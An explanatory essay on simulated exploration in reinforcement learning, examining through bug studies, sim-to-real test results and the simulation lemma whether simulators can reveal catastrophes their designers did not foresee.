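# Whether a simulator can contain the catastrophes its designers did not foresee

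## Simulated exploration and the assumption behind it

Simulated exploration trains a learning machine by letting it make its early mistakes in a computer model of the world instead of the real one. Engineers use it mainly with reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. A simulated robot can fall off a simulated roof ten thousand times without damaging any hardware. Whether this makes the agent safer depends on what its designers put into the model and what they left out because they failed to foresee it.

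### Why one bad trial can matter

An agent that always took the action it currently rated highest would never discover that it had rated another one too low. So it has to explore, which means trying actions with unknown results to learn from them. The common methods are crude. Epsilon-greedy exploration occasionally picks an action at random, and R-max treats anything unfamiliar as if it were excellent. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a list of research problems about accidents in machine learning, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) noted that neither method includes any way to avoid danger. They suspected that more sophisticated exploration could do even greater harm, because an agent that consistently follows a bad plan can get into more trouble than one that acts at random.

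*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) estimates that DQN, a standard game-playing agent, makes around a million catastrophic mistakes during training, such as jumping off a cliff. These mistakes don't matter because the game restarts after each one.

Much of the theory of exploration assumes that the environment is ergodic, meaning that an agent that acts suitably can eventually get from any state to any other, so it can always start again. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, described this as a world in which "any mistake can be forgiven eventually" and pointed out that most physical systems are not ergodic. A robot helicopter that has crashed, for example, cannot recover by itself. They proposed allowing only behaviour from which the agent could still return to its starting point with at least a chosen probability. Deciding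 whether such behaviour exists is computationally intractable in general, so they used a stricter rule that a computer can check. Both rules require the agent to have some idea of what its actions do before it tries them.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that some agents will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or become so restricted that they could not destroy themselves if they tried. The result applies to any agent whose behaviour is guaranteed to approach the best possible, from wherever it finds itself, in any environment a computer could describe. Such an agent can never finally rule out that some neglected course of action is better, so it has to keep trying everything, infinitely often. Every event, including the agent's own destruction, therefore either happens eventually or passes permanently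 out of the agent's reach. The proof assumes that the environment never offers near-maximal reward forever, since an agent that found such a place could stop exploring.

No practical robot needs a guarantee that strong, and Cohen and colleagues give it up in their alternative agent, which leaves exploration to a mentor and aims only to do at least as well as the mentor. But the theorem does rule out an agent safely learning about every danger from its own experience. A catastrophe is an outcome so harmful or irreversible that it must not happen even once during learning. Knowledge of catastrophes therefore has to come from some source other than experiencing them, and a simulator is one candidate.

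### A program in place of the world

Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists mainly of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. A state is one way things can be (the floor is dirty, the mop is wet, the robot is by the door). A transition probability, written T(s′ | s, a), is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. A reward is a numerical score for what happens. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and learning means finding a policy that collects a lot of reward over time.

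In a real building, nobody has the table of transition probabilities, and physics and the people in the building determine the next state. A simulator is a program that takes the current state and the agent's action and returns a new state and a reward. It also implicitly fixes the set of states that can ever occur. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the simulated process in which the agent learns its policy from the real process in which the policy then runs. An agent trained entirely in the simulated process learns to perform well there, and that performance carries over to the real world to the extent that the two processes agree.

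### The proposal of 2016

Amodei and colleagues began with the existing practice of programming around known dangers. For example, a robot helicopter can override its learned policy and spin its propellers to gain height when it comes too close to the ground. They wrote that this works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them ahead of time. An agent running a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation can probably fail in too many ways for anyone to list.

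They then reviewed six lines of research and gave simulation one short paragraph. The more of its exploration an agent does in simulation, the less opportunity it has to cause a catastrophe. They suggested that the agent might learn about danger there and then adopt a more conservative policy when it acts in the world. Doing as much exploration as possible in a simulator before acting for real can be called simulate-first exploration. They said some real exploration would "probably always be necessary", because a simulator cannot perfectly capture many complex situations, and they warned in passing that agents can overfit to the particular catastrophes they train on.

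A decade later, part of this is everyday engineering. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, reports that legged robots trained entirely in simulation now routinely walk in the real world without further training, while robots that handle objects typically still need some real data. But walking is a favorable case for simulation, because the obvious danger is falling over and physics engines already include gravity.

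The 2016 text objects to hard-coded safeguards because designers cannot list every failure. It concedes that simulators may be inaccurate, but it does not address the fact that their designers may overlook the same failures. Simulators avoid part of this problem, since a designer who models gravity and the shape of the floor does not need to list the ways a robot can fall. Most of the argument about simulated exploration is about how much of the problem remains.

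### Three simulated houses

For an agent to learn caution from a simulated accident, the simulator must represent the dangerous state, reproduce the path that leads to it, and count the result as harm. The 2016 proposal assumes that the simulator does all three, but does not state this. The three requirements correspond roughly to the states, transitions and rewards of the decision process, and Amodei and colleagues' running example shows how each can fail. They imagine a cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping but should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Suppose its designers have it practise in a simulated house.

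In one version of the simulated house, the designers have modelled rooms, furniture and dirt but left the electrical outlets off the walls. The robot runs its wet mop along the bottom of the wall thousands of times and finds that this works. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this sort of failure, using the example of a driving simulator without ambulances or fire engines. A car trained there would confidently keep driving when it met a real ambulance, instead of pulling over. They define a blind spot as a simulator state in which the agent's learned action is unacceptable in at least one of the real states that look the same to the agent. The mopping robot can't tell a bare wall from a wall with an outlet, so no amount of simulated practice can teach it to treat them differently. A single accident in the real house would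 show that the action is unacceptable, but mopping a hundred walls safely would not show that it is acceptable, because the next wall might have an outlet. The method that Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose gets the missing information from outside the simulator, by relying on an overseer who can see the distinctions the agent misses.

In another version, the simulator includes the outlets but does not model water conducting electricity. When the mop touches an outlet, the outlet gets wet and the simulation continues. A robot trained this way may be more dangerous than one that has never encountered an outlet. If wiping dusty outlets earns reward, the robot has practised the dangerous action and learned to prefer it.

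*Physical AI* distinguishes two kinds of error in simulated dynamics, a wrong parameter and a missing mechanism. Designers who had included conduction but set the resistance of water too high could measure it and correct the number, or train the robot across a range of values that they hope includes the true one. If the simulator doesn't model electricity at all, it has no such parameter to correct or vary. Simulators that learn from recordings can capture things that are hard to write down as equations. But footage of competent cleaners would contain very few mops in outlets, and a model trained mostly on successful demonstrations tends to predict that actions succeed.

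The simulation can also fail at an earlier step. Liu and colleagues count differences between the actions available in simulation and in reality as a separate source of error. If the simulated arm cannot lift the mop as high as the outlet, the robot never encounters the faulty electricity.

The last version has outlets and conducting water, but no penalty for a short circuit. The program computes the current, trips the breaker and turns off the lights, while the reward counts only clean floor. Amodei and colleagues describe the general problem: a designer who rewards one aspect of a large environment implicitly expresses indifference to the others. *Physical AI* calls the robotic form an objective gap and gives the example of a part that reaches the right depth in simulation, which the program records as a success, but would not hold in a real fixture. For software agents, Liu and colleagues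 point to delay and money, which simulated rewards often leave out. This failure is the easiest for designers to correct because the log records it, whereas the log from the house without outlets has no such entry. Anyone who reads the log will see the breaker trip, and can add a penalty and train the robot again.

All the conditions have to hold for the same danger. If a simulated house has perfectly modeled outlets and electricity but no penalty for a short circuit, an agent trained in it learns no more caution about outlets than one trained in a house with no outlets.

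### What the designers missed and what the simulator lacks

In the dispute about simulators, an unknown unknown is a danger that the designers have not thought of, as opposed to one they know about but cannot measure, such as exactly how slippery a wet floor gets. The term can also refer to what a machine does not know. *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles* (Madala and Do, 2021) separates what is unknown to the engineers, to the vehicle and to a single model inside it. For example, a traffic-sign detector may be unable to recognize pedestrians that another detector in the same car can find. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) applies the term to a state outside the agent's own awareness.

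An unmodelled hazard is a danger that exists in the world but cannot occur in the simulator, whether or not anyone knows of it. The missing outlets may be one that every designer knew about but nobody had time to draw. An unforeseen combination is a danger that nobody predicted but that arises from parts the simulator does contain. Suppose the program includes conducting water, a sloping floor and an extension lead, and the robot starts leaving its bucket at the top of the slope. Nobody wrote a flooded extension lead into the program, but one can occur there, so the simulator contains an unknown unknown. An unscored harm is an outcome that occurs in the simulator but is not recorded as damage, such as the short circuit that carries no penalty.

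Fidelity is how closely a simulator's behaviour matches that of the thing it simulates. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) defines it as accuracy about "selected properties". A simulator can therefore match some properties and miss others, as when a simulated house has photographically exact outlets but no electricity. The paper uses "false confidence" for the result when a simulator is gentler than reality, and "false alarms" for simulated failures that do not recur in the world. The first two houses produce false confidence.

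The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how an agent performs in the simulator and in the world. *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (2025) writes it as G(π) = ψ_sim(π) − ψ_real(π), where π is the policy and ψ is a measure of success (higher is better). In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), a set of tasks for a robot arm, every policy tested succeeded more often in simulation than in reality, by 9 to 31 percentage points. In 57 of the 67 matched trials with different outcomes, the robot succeeded in simulation and failed in reality. Real scores on one group of tasks were low because the real plastic bin weighed much less than the simulated one and was easier to knock out of place.

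A gap of this kind is a difference between averages, so it is poor at revealing rare disasters. If a wet mop in an outlet ruined one real run in ten thousand and no simulated runs, it would add a hundredth of a percentage point to the gap, too little to notice beside the effect of the light bin.

Here, "contain" therefore mainly means "include": can a simulator include a catastrophe, so that the agent encounters it there before it acts in the real world? "Contain" can also mean keeping the effects inside, as a laboratory contains a virus. This meaning matters too, because an agent practising in a simulated house still runs on a real computer, and its actions could have effects outside the simulation.

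Opinions on the main question fall into three camps. The first holds that even a rough simulator prevents most accidents, because most accidents are ordinary and designers know how to simulate them. The second holds that a simulator contains only the dangers its builders knew about, so an agent can never learn about other dangers by exploring it. The third holds that simulators can be made to reveal dangers nobody foresaw. *Go-Explore* (2019) reflects this hope in suggesting that researchers use a search algorithm to find diverse simulated catastrophes, then train more careful agents on them.

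## The case that even a rough simulator prevents most accidents

The argument for rough simulators is that most machine failures have simple causes, such as a missing check or a number in the wrong unit. Even a crude simulator will reveal these failures, because they can occur without an accurate model of the world. Each accident that happens in the simulator harms nobody and replaces one that would have happened outside it. People who hold this view accept that some failures will get past any simulator, but they don't see that as a reason not to prevent the ordinary ones.

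Learning agents should benefit a lot from a rough simulator, because they make many mistakes early on. An agent that keeps walking off cliffs can learn to avoid them in a simulator with only a cliff and a rule for falling. But most of the evidence comes from handwritten software, because researchers can count the bugs recorded in it over many years.

### Bugs in autopilots

ArduPilot is open-source autopilot software used by more than a million drones, planes and small ground vehicles. In *Crashing simulated planes is cheap*, Timperley, Afzal and colleagues (2018) asked how many of ArduPilot's past bugs a simulator could have revealed. They expected that most would be impractical to reproduce because they would depend on simultaneous events or on the vehicle's surroundings.

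The researchers started with the 29,081 changes that developers had made to the code before October 2017. A script kept those that altered source code, had the word "bug" or "fix" in their description, and concerned the control programs for copters, planes or rovers. It also removed changes to documentation and the like, which left 333. Two researchers independently judged each change, a third person settled their 57 disagreements, and the final list had 228 bugs.

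The researchers examined what it would take to trigger each of the 228 bugs. Ten needed physical hardware, such as a board with very little memory. Thirteen needed several events at once, and 22 needed something in the environment, such as wind or a person to throw the plane into the air. At least 183 bugs, or 80 percent, needed none of these.

One of the bugs came from a missing "break" statement, the instruction that tells a program to stop at the end of one case instead of running on into the next. When a pilot told a disarmed copter to release its parachute, the program ran on, armed the copter and spun one of its motors. A simulator can show this without modelling aerodynamics, as long as it accepts a parachute command, records whether the copter is armed, and has the parachute feature switched on in its settings. Dependence on settings was the most common obstacle, with 81 of the 228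 bugs appearing only under particular ones. Trying more settings would have helped reveal these bugs in a way that better physics would not.

The count has some weaknesses. The researchers classified most bugs by reading the fix and ran the faulty program only in some cases. They also left out ArduPilot's submarine software because it had no simulator, which biases the result in favour of simulation.

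In *A Study on Software Bugs in Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Taylor, Boubin and colleagues (2021) did a similar count with 277 bugs from ArduPilot and PX4, another widely used autopilot. They found that 74 percent appear under default settings, 20 percent need changed settings, and 6 percent need particular hardware or timing. However, they state in their conclusion that simulation can reproduce 43 percent of the bugs, which is less than half, and they don't explain how this fits with the other figures. Both sets of figures could be right, because a bug that needs no special conditions might still not appear in a simulator.

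The result for spacecraft software falls between these two. Grottke and colleagues (2010), whom Timperley and colleagues cite in support of their own work, examined 520 faults in the onboard software of 14 NASA missions and found that 61.4 percent did not depend on complex conditions.

A simple bug can cause a failure that involves much of a robot. Timperley (2024) describes a collection of 221 bugs from seven systems built on ROS, a common software framework for robots. The failures typically spanned several components, but most fixes changed only a few lines in one file. This is a reason to simulate the whole robot, even roughly, as well as test its parts separately.

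### Robots on rough ground

Navigation should be a harder test for a rough simulator than flight commands, because a ground robot has to cope with whatever it drives over. In *Can Robot Navigation Bugs Be Found in Simulation?*, Sotiropoulos, Waeselynck and colleagues (2017) went through 33 bugs from the history of Mana, an experimental robot for rough terrain. Only one needed a high-fidelity simulator. It involved mechanical vibration, which their simulator left out. Their research group at the French laboratory LAAS takes the general view, in *Software testing of stand-alone systems*, that most of these faults don't require fine physics and can be found in low-fidelity simulation.

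All these counts begin with bugs that someone had already found. A later LAAS study, *The virtual lands of Oz*, avoided this by comparing simulated tests with field tests of software whose faults nobody yet knew. Oz is a small robot that weeds between rows of vegetables. Its maker, the French company Naïo Technologies, had a simulator but thought it too unrealistic, and usually ran only one simulated test before taking the robot outside. The simulator treated the wheels as plain cylinders and ignored friction with the ground, because an accurate model of wheels on soil had been too slow to run.

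The LAAS researchers randomly generated a wide variety of virtual crop fields, ran the robot's software in them and sorted the failures. Meanwhile, Naïo tested the robot outdoors, and the researchers did not learn the results of those tests until the final comparison.

Five field sessions revealed five distinct software problems, and three of them also appeared in the simulator. One of those three, a fault in the robot's U-turns, caused most of the field failures and led Naïo to rewrite that part of the program from scratch. The simulator also showed that the robot needed more room to turn than the company had specified, a real problem that the field testers had missed.

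The simulator missed two problems, both because it lacked realism. In real camera images, the robot sometimes saw one red marker stake as two, but the simulated images were too crisp to cause this error. The simulator also ignored friction, so it could not reproduce the skidding that made the robot stop too far outside the field. It raised two false alarms as well, one from its crude physics and one from a fault in its scripts.

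One of the three successes depended on information from the field tests. The robot sometimes started a row out of line and left the first few metres unweeded. It did this in simulation too, but the researchers had switched off their check on its distance from the plants. The problem showed up in their results only after they heard about the field tests and added a revised check. Until then it was an unscored harm, which a better model of the field would not have revealed.

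### From the simulator to the track

To measure how often a simulator is right about a situation, you have to run that situation both in the simulator and in the real world. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) did this with a self-driving car in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. They built a digital copy of part of a test track in California and simulated 1,294 versions of one scenario, in which the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. The versions differed in when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they stood still. The researchers counted a run as unsafe if the car's centre came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian's, which happened in 2 percent of the simulated runs.

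The researchers then picked seven of the simulated tests and repeated them on the real track, with a real car and a dummy on a moving platform.

| Verdict in simulation | Tests | Runs on the track | Runs where the verdict held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 (62.5%) |
| Safe | 5 | 15 | 14 (93.3%) |

The car hit the dummy in one of the five unsafe runs. In the run that was expected to be safe but was not, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, although the simulator had predicted a distance of 5.85 metres.

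With so few runs, one failure in 15 is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from less than 1 percent to about 32 percent, if the runs are treated as independent. But the comparison was stricter than it looks, because the researchers deliberately chose three of the five safe tests to be close to dangerous, and the near miss came from one of those three.

People who favour rough simulators care more about the practical result than the exact percentages. About eight people needed half a day to set up the track and another half-day to do around 25 runs, so they could not have tried a thousand versions there. Two tests chosen using the simulator produced five of the six unsafe runs, including the only collision, even though the simulator was not accurate in detail. Fremont and colleagues compared the paths of the real and simulated cars and found worst-case deviations on the order of 5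 to 11 metres or seconds, too large for any formal guarantee about the real car.

*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) describes tests of the LeoRover, a small wheeled robot that a neural network steers around a track using camera images. The researchers searched for small changes to these images that would make the robot leave the track. They tried 60 of the changes on the real robot and twice each in the simulator, which gave 120 comparisons. The real robot left the track in 58 of the 61 comparisons where the simulator predicted a failure, but also in 28 of the 59 where it predicted a safe run.

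The simulator's "safe" verdicts were correct 93 percent of the time for the car but only 53 percent of the time for the LeoRover. Much of this difference probably comes from the choice of tests. Every LeoRover test was an attempt to make the robot fail, and most succeeded on the real robot, so even a fairly good simulator would have missed many failures. The share of real failures that the simulator predicted is more informative. It was 5 out of 6 for the car and 58 out of 86, or 67 percent, for the LeoRover. The real LeoRover track also had tighter turns than the simulated one and left the robot less room to recover, which may explain some of the misses.

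Engineers who test robots report something similar. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) studied Surrealist, a tool that searches for difficult simulated scenarios for an industrial inspection robot. All eight participants rated the tool effective or very effective at finding unknown failures. They said the simulated failures matched ones from real robots, though one of them would still retest in the real world.

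*In the Driver's Seat* (2026) is a study of several companies that test automated driving. Participants described simulators that are good enough to test a car's planning and control but not its perception, because shadows, reflections and sensor quirks are hard to reproduce. That fits the tests on the Californian track, where the researchers attributed four of the six unsafe runs to planning. In most of these four, the car kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking. The researchers attributed the collision to perception, because the car failed to detect the dummy for at least a second.

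*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents that write programs for physical machines, reports that simulation catches errors using few resources and reduces the number of risky physical trials. It also describes a controller for a robotic endoscope that looked sound when researchers replayed recorded data but completed none of its 16 physical attempts, each of which ended in an emergency stop. Replaying recordings is a weaker test than simulation, because the recorded data can't respond to what the controller does.

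### How many accidents remain

Suppose a fleet of robots would have 1,000 accidents a year without any simulation. Of these, 950 have causes that the simulator models, and it catches 90 percent of those in time for the designers to fix them. That prevents 855 accidents and leaves 145, of which 95 have causes that the simulator models but didn't catch in time, and 50 have causes that it doesn't model.

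More generally, if N is the original number of accidents, m is the share whose causes the simulator models, and c is the share of those that it catches, then the number left is

N × (1 − m × c).

With the figures above, this is 1,000 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.90) = 145.

Running more tests in the same simulator can only raise c, the catch rate. If c rises from 90 to 99 percent, about 60 accidents remain. The simulator can't show 50 of these, so the share of accidents it can't show rises from 5 percent of the original total to more than 80 percent of the remainder. Even a perfect catch rate can't bring the total below 50. Someone who favours rough simulators can accept this and still point out that 145 accidents, the total when c is 90 percent, are far fewer than 1,000.

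The figures in this example are invented, and the experiments suggest that they are optimistic. The LeoRover simulator predicted 67 percent of the real failures. If that is the catch rate and m stays at 95 percent, about 360 accidents remain. If m is only 80 percent, the lower bound from the first ArduPilot count, about 460 remain, so the simulator prevents slightly more than half. If m is 43 percent, the figure in the conclusion of Taylor and colleagues, the simulator could not prevent most accidents even with a perfect catch rate. These numbers come from very different machines, so combining them gives only a sense of the range.

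Measuring c is much easier than measuring m. The researchers who tested the car and the LeoRover took all their test situations from the simulator, so they could measure how often it was right about those, but not how often a real car or robot meets a situation the simulator doesn't include.

The arithmetic also assumes that designers fix every problem the simulator reveals and don't respond to good results by sending robots into more dangerous places.

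### Failures that a test could have caught

A simulator prevents an accident only if somebody runs the right test. Timperley and colleagues mention the ExoMars lander, which crashed in October 2016 at a cost of about $350 million. When investigators later recreated the circumstances in simulation, the simulated lander crashed too, but by then the result could help only with the investigation.

Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, found many missed opportunities of this kind in software that stores and processes data across many computers. They randomly sampled 198 high-priority, user-reported failures from the developers' records of five such systems. They classed 48 of these as catastrophic because all or most users lost access to the system or lost their data.

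Ninety-two percent of the catastrophic failures began with a smaller error that the software detected but handled badly. Simple tests of the error-handling code would have exposed the fault in 58 percent of the catastrophic failures. In one failure, which left jobs hanging on a cluster of 4,000 machines, the error-handling code contained only a log message and a comment reading "TODO".

These systems often run on hundreds or thousands of machines. A cluster of three or fewer is in effect a rough simulator of the full system, and it was enough to reproduce 98 percent of the failures in the sample.

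But reproducing a known failure is much easier than finding an unknown one. In the same sample, 77 percent of the failures required more than one event, and in 88 percent of those the order of events mattered. Developers had already tested these systems heavily, so the sample contains failures their tests had missed. Yuan and colleagues doubted that trying more inputs and injecting more errors would find the rest, because there are too many possible sequences. They suggested starting from the error-handling code and working backwards to a test that would trigger it.

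This is partly an argument for giving a learning agent more simulated practice. Exploration already involves trying unusual sequences of actions, and the agent can try far more of them in a simulator than in the world.

### What bug archives leave out

The main weakness in this evidence is that an archive contains only the failures that somebody noticed, reported and fixed. Timperley and colleagues acknowledge that simple bugs may dominate their sample because they are easier for users to report and for developers to fix. At one stage of their filtering, Taylor and colleagues cut 1,379 closed reports that developers had labelled as bugs to the 489 that came with an accepted fix. A drone that flew away for reasons nobody ever worked out would not be in their data.

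Timperley and colleagues reply that ArduPilot remains popular, which suggests that its developers have fixed the bugs that most interfered with its use. This inference is reasonable for everyday faults but not for rare ones, because a fault that destroys one aircraft in a hundred thousand would hardly affect the software's popularity.

Yuan and colleagues have a better reply, because they used old failures to look for new ones. They turned three patterns of bad error handling into an automatic checker and ran it on nine widely used systems, where it found 121 new bugs. So at least some of the bugs missing from the archives resemble the bugs recorded there. But the checker can't find bugs that don't fit one of its three patterns.

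The study of the weeding robot answers the objection most directly, because the researchers didn't choose from a list of known bugs. But they did only about five to ten hours of field testing, over five sessions that typically allowed one or two hours each. A danger that arises once in a thousand hours would probably not have appeared.

It is also unclear how far results about hand-written programs apply to learned behaviour. A neural network's mistakes may depend on image details that a rough simulator gets wrong, rather than on coding errors such as a missing "break" statement. The simulator missed a third of the failures of the LeoRover's neural network, which is closer to the agents that simulated exploration is meant for. None of these studies covers language-model agents, which practise with emulated software tools instead of simulated physics.

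Counting bugs also ignores how much harm each one does. If the simulator mostly misses severe bugs, 145 remaining accidents might be worse than 1,000 minor ones. Defenders of rough simulators reply that bugs with simple triggers are often severe too. Timperley and colleagues cite a study of other software by Cotroneo and colleagues (2013), which found no link between how complex a bug's trigger was and how severe developers considered the bug.

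The autopilot data are roughly consistent with this. Taylor and colleagues classed 59 of their 277 bugs as dangerous, meaning they could make the aircraft crash or fly out of the pilot's control. In one case, the GPS failed and reported a speed of zero, so the autopilot treated the plane as stalled and shut it down in mid-air. A simulator can show this by switching off the simulated GPS. Nearly 70 percent of the dangerous bugs appeared under default settings with no special hardware or timing, compared with 74 percent of all the bugs, a difference of two or three bugs among the 59.

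## The case that a simulator holds only the dangers its builders knew

In the robot fleet example, 50 accidents a year remained no matter how many tests anyone ran, because the simulator didn't model their causes. People who think a simulator holds only the dangers its builders knew care most about these accidents.

### Rare events and impossible ones

The argument starts from the difference between an event that is rare in the simulator and one that is impossible there. A faster computer can complete more runs, which makes a rare event more likely to occur at least once but cannot produce an impossible one. Suppose each run has a probability p of producing a short circuit. The chance that at least one of n independent runs produces it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 10,000, this chance is 63 percent for 10,000 runs and about 99 percent for 46,000. If p is zero, the chance is zero for any number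 of runs.

Leaving an event out of a simulator can also teach the agent something false, as in the simulated house where water doesn't conduct electricity. The probabilities of the possible next states must add up to 1, so the short circuit's share goes to a harmless outcome, such as a damp outlet. Each time the agent wets the outlet, the result counts as more evidence that doing so is safe.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out that an expert could complete the simulator's set of states if the real set were known beforehand, but sceptics say designers lack that knowledge. Their method for finding blind spots assumes that the blind spots correlate with something the agent can perceive. For example, an agent with no concept of an ambulance may still notice an unusually large vehicle, but the method would also miss a hazard with no visible sign.

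Careful statistics can't solve the agent's problem either. A Bayesian agent gives each of many possible models of the world a starting probability, then multiplies it by how well the model predicted what happened, so a model that starts at zero stays at zero. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent for cases where its designers cannot define every bad outcome. It takes its most probable models until they cover, say, 95 percent of its belief, and chooses the policy that does best in the worst of them. They prove that such an agent, if sufficiently pessimistic, will probably never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before, even if nobody could have described the event in advance. But the proof assumes that the true world is among the agent's models. Cohen and Hutter can make this assumption harmless by including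 every world that a computer could describe, but the calculation is then intractable in general. An agent whose models all came from simulators without electricity would not satisfy the assumption.

Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, doubt that even diligent builders could list every danger for machines such as self-driving cars, which work in what they call an open context. Nobody can specify such an environment well enough to define the right behaviour for every set of conditions, because some conditions are unknown or even unknowable. The environment also changes, so a simulated house that is complete when the robot ships becomes incomplete when a resident buys a newly invented appliance. According to *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026), simulated data is also typically clean and often lacks the rare events found in real data, and an agent trained on it inherits the gap.

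### The simulation lemma

Defenders of simulators can cite the simulation lemma, which roughly states that a small error in the simulator causes only a small error in judging a policy. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) proved and named the lemma.

The lemma concerns a policy's value, V, which is the total reward it can expect to collect. Each later step counts for a little less than the one before, by a factor γ just below 1. Suppose the simulator's rewards are never wrong by more than ε_R. Suppose also that for any state and action, the errors in its transition probabilities, added up over all the possible next states, never exceed ε_P. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) gives the standard bound on the difference between the value in the simulator, V̂, and the value in the world:

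|V̂ − V| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_P V_max / (2(1 − γ))

1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps the agent looks ahead, which is 100 if γ is 0.99. The first part of the bound is the error in rewards, accumulated over those steps. The second part multiplies the chance of predicting the wrong next state by V_max, the largest value any policy could have. The lowest possible reward in this version is zero, but Kearns and Singh note that designers can handle negative rewards by adding a constant to every reward. V_max then measures the distance between the best possible outcome and the worst.

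For ordinary errors, the lemma's bound is small. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step for cleaning, and the best possible value is 100. At each step, the real robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting stuck for good and earning nothing more, which the simulator leaves out. The simulator therefore sets the probability of getting stuck 0.0001 too low and the probability of carrying on 0.0001 too high, so ε_P is 0.0002. By the lemma, the simulator overrates the policy by less than 1 point out of 100.

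### A missing catastrophe in numbers

Now suppose the event missing from the simulator would lose the robot 1,000,000 points. If the event has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening at each step, the expected loss is 100 points per step, so a robot that appears to earn 1 point per step in the simulator actually loses 99 on average.

The table applies the lemma to three versions of the missing event. In each, the event ends the robot's work, and the cost is the total discounted loss that follows.

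| Cost of the missing event | Value in the simulator | Value in the world | Largest error the lemma allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the robot only gets stuck) | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | −9,704 | 9,901 |

Every row uses the same simulator, with the same error in its probabilities, and its logs would look identical. The rows differ only in the size of the loss from what the simulator omits. To guarantee an error of at most 1 point in the bottom row, the missing probability could be no more than about 1 in 100 million per step.

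*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that the standard bound is too pessimistic for agents that look far ahead, because it counts more and more probability as misplaced until the total exceeds 1. Lobel and Parr derive the smallest bound that always holds. For the bottom row it is 9,804, exactly the size of the simulator's mistake. The two match because the worst case for the simulation lemma has the same structure as a catastrophe that the simulator leaves out. To prove that their bound can't be improved, Lobel and Parr construct two worlds. In one, the agent stays in a good state forever. In the other, each step carries a small chance of slipping into a bad state with no way out.

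Training makes the problem worse because the agent chooses its policy using the simulator's estimates. Suppose the robot can mop along the wall, earning 1 point per step and running the hidden risk in the bottom row, or stay in the middle of the room and safely earn 0.9. In the simulator, these policies are worth 100 and 90, so the agent learns to mop along the wall. Their real values are −9,704 and 90. Lobel and Parr show that an agent trained on the wrong model can lose up to twice the bound, because the simulator may underestimate the best real policy as well as overestimate the one the agent learns.

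The lemma also requires the simulator and the world to share the same states. A simulated house without outlets doesn't meet this condition. Its designers could make the lemma apply by adding a state for the wet outlet and giving it probability zero, but they would have to know about the outlet first. They also can't calculate ε_P, the largest error over all states and actions, without knowing the real probabilities everywhere.

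Kearns and Singh avoided this difficulty because their algorithm builds its model from experience in the real environment, rather than using a simulator written in advance. It treats a state as known only after trying every action there many times. Other things being equal, the required number of trials grows with the fourth power of the largest possible return, so a range of returns ten times wider requires 10,000 times as many trials. These include trials of the catastrophic action, and a simulator is supposed to replace this kind of exploration.

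### Decision makers who don't know all their options

The lemma assumes that the list of states and actions is complete. Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, asked what happens when it isn't. Their decision maker knows only some of the available actions but realises that there may be others, like a new video-game player who uses the arrow keys and doesn't know that the game also responds to eye movements. The decision maker looks for hidden actions by playing a special "explore" action, which leaves the state unchanged and sometimes reveals a new action. The model describes the difficulty of the search by D(j, t), the chance that attempt t succeeds when j actions are still hidden and all earlier attempts have failed.

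Whether the decision maker can learn to do nearly as well as possible depends on the sum D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) and so on. If the sum is infinite, Halpern and colleagues give an algorithm that succeeds. They prove that if the sum is finite and no single attempt is certain to work, every algorithm falls short of the best policy by at least some fixed amount in some environments.

Whether a search eventually finds a hidden action depends on how quickly the chance of finding it falls. Suppose the chance of finding it on attempt t is 1/(t + 1). The chance that it remains hidden after t attempts is then also 1/(t + 1), which falls to 1 percent after 99 attempts. If the chance of finding it is instead 1/(t + 1)², as in an example from the paper, the chance that it remains hidden is (t + 2)/(2(t + 1)), which is 50.5 percent after 99 attempts and never falls to half. This is true even if the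 decision maker knows that exactly one action is missing and how much it would earn.

When success is possible, the time it takes depends on how fast the sum grows. If the sum grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of attempts, the time is polynomial in the size of the problem. If it grows only like the logarithm of the logarithm, the time can be exponential. Random search through a finite, known set of possibilities is one of the polynomial cases, because the chance of success stays constant. Halpern and colleagues give the example of learning to fly a helicopter, whose control settings can be divided into a finite number of combinations. *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (Rong, Halpern and Saxena, 2020) extended the approach to continuous movements and applied it to a humanoid robot learning to walk, where only a few of a huge number of possible actions are useful.

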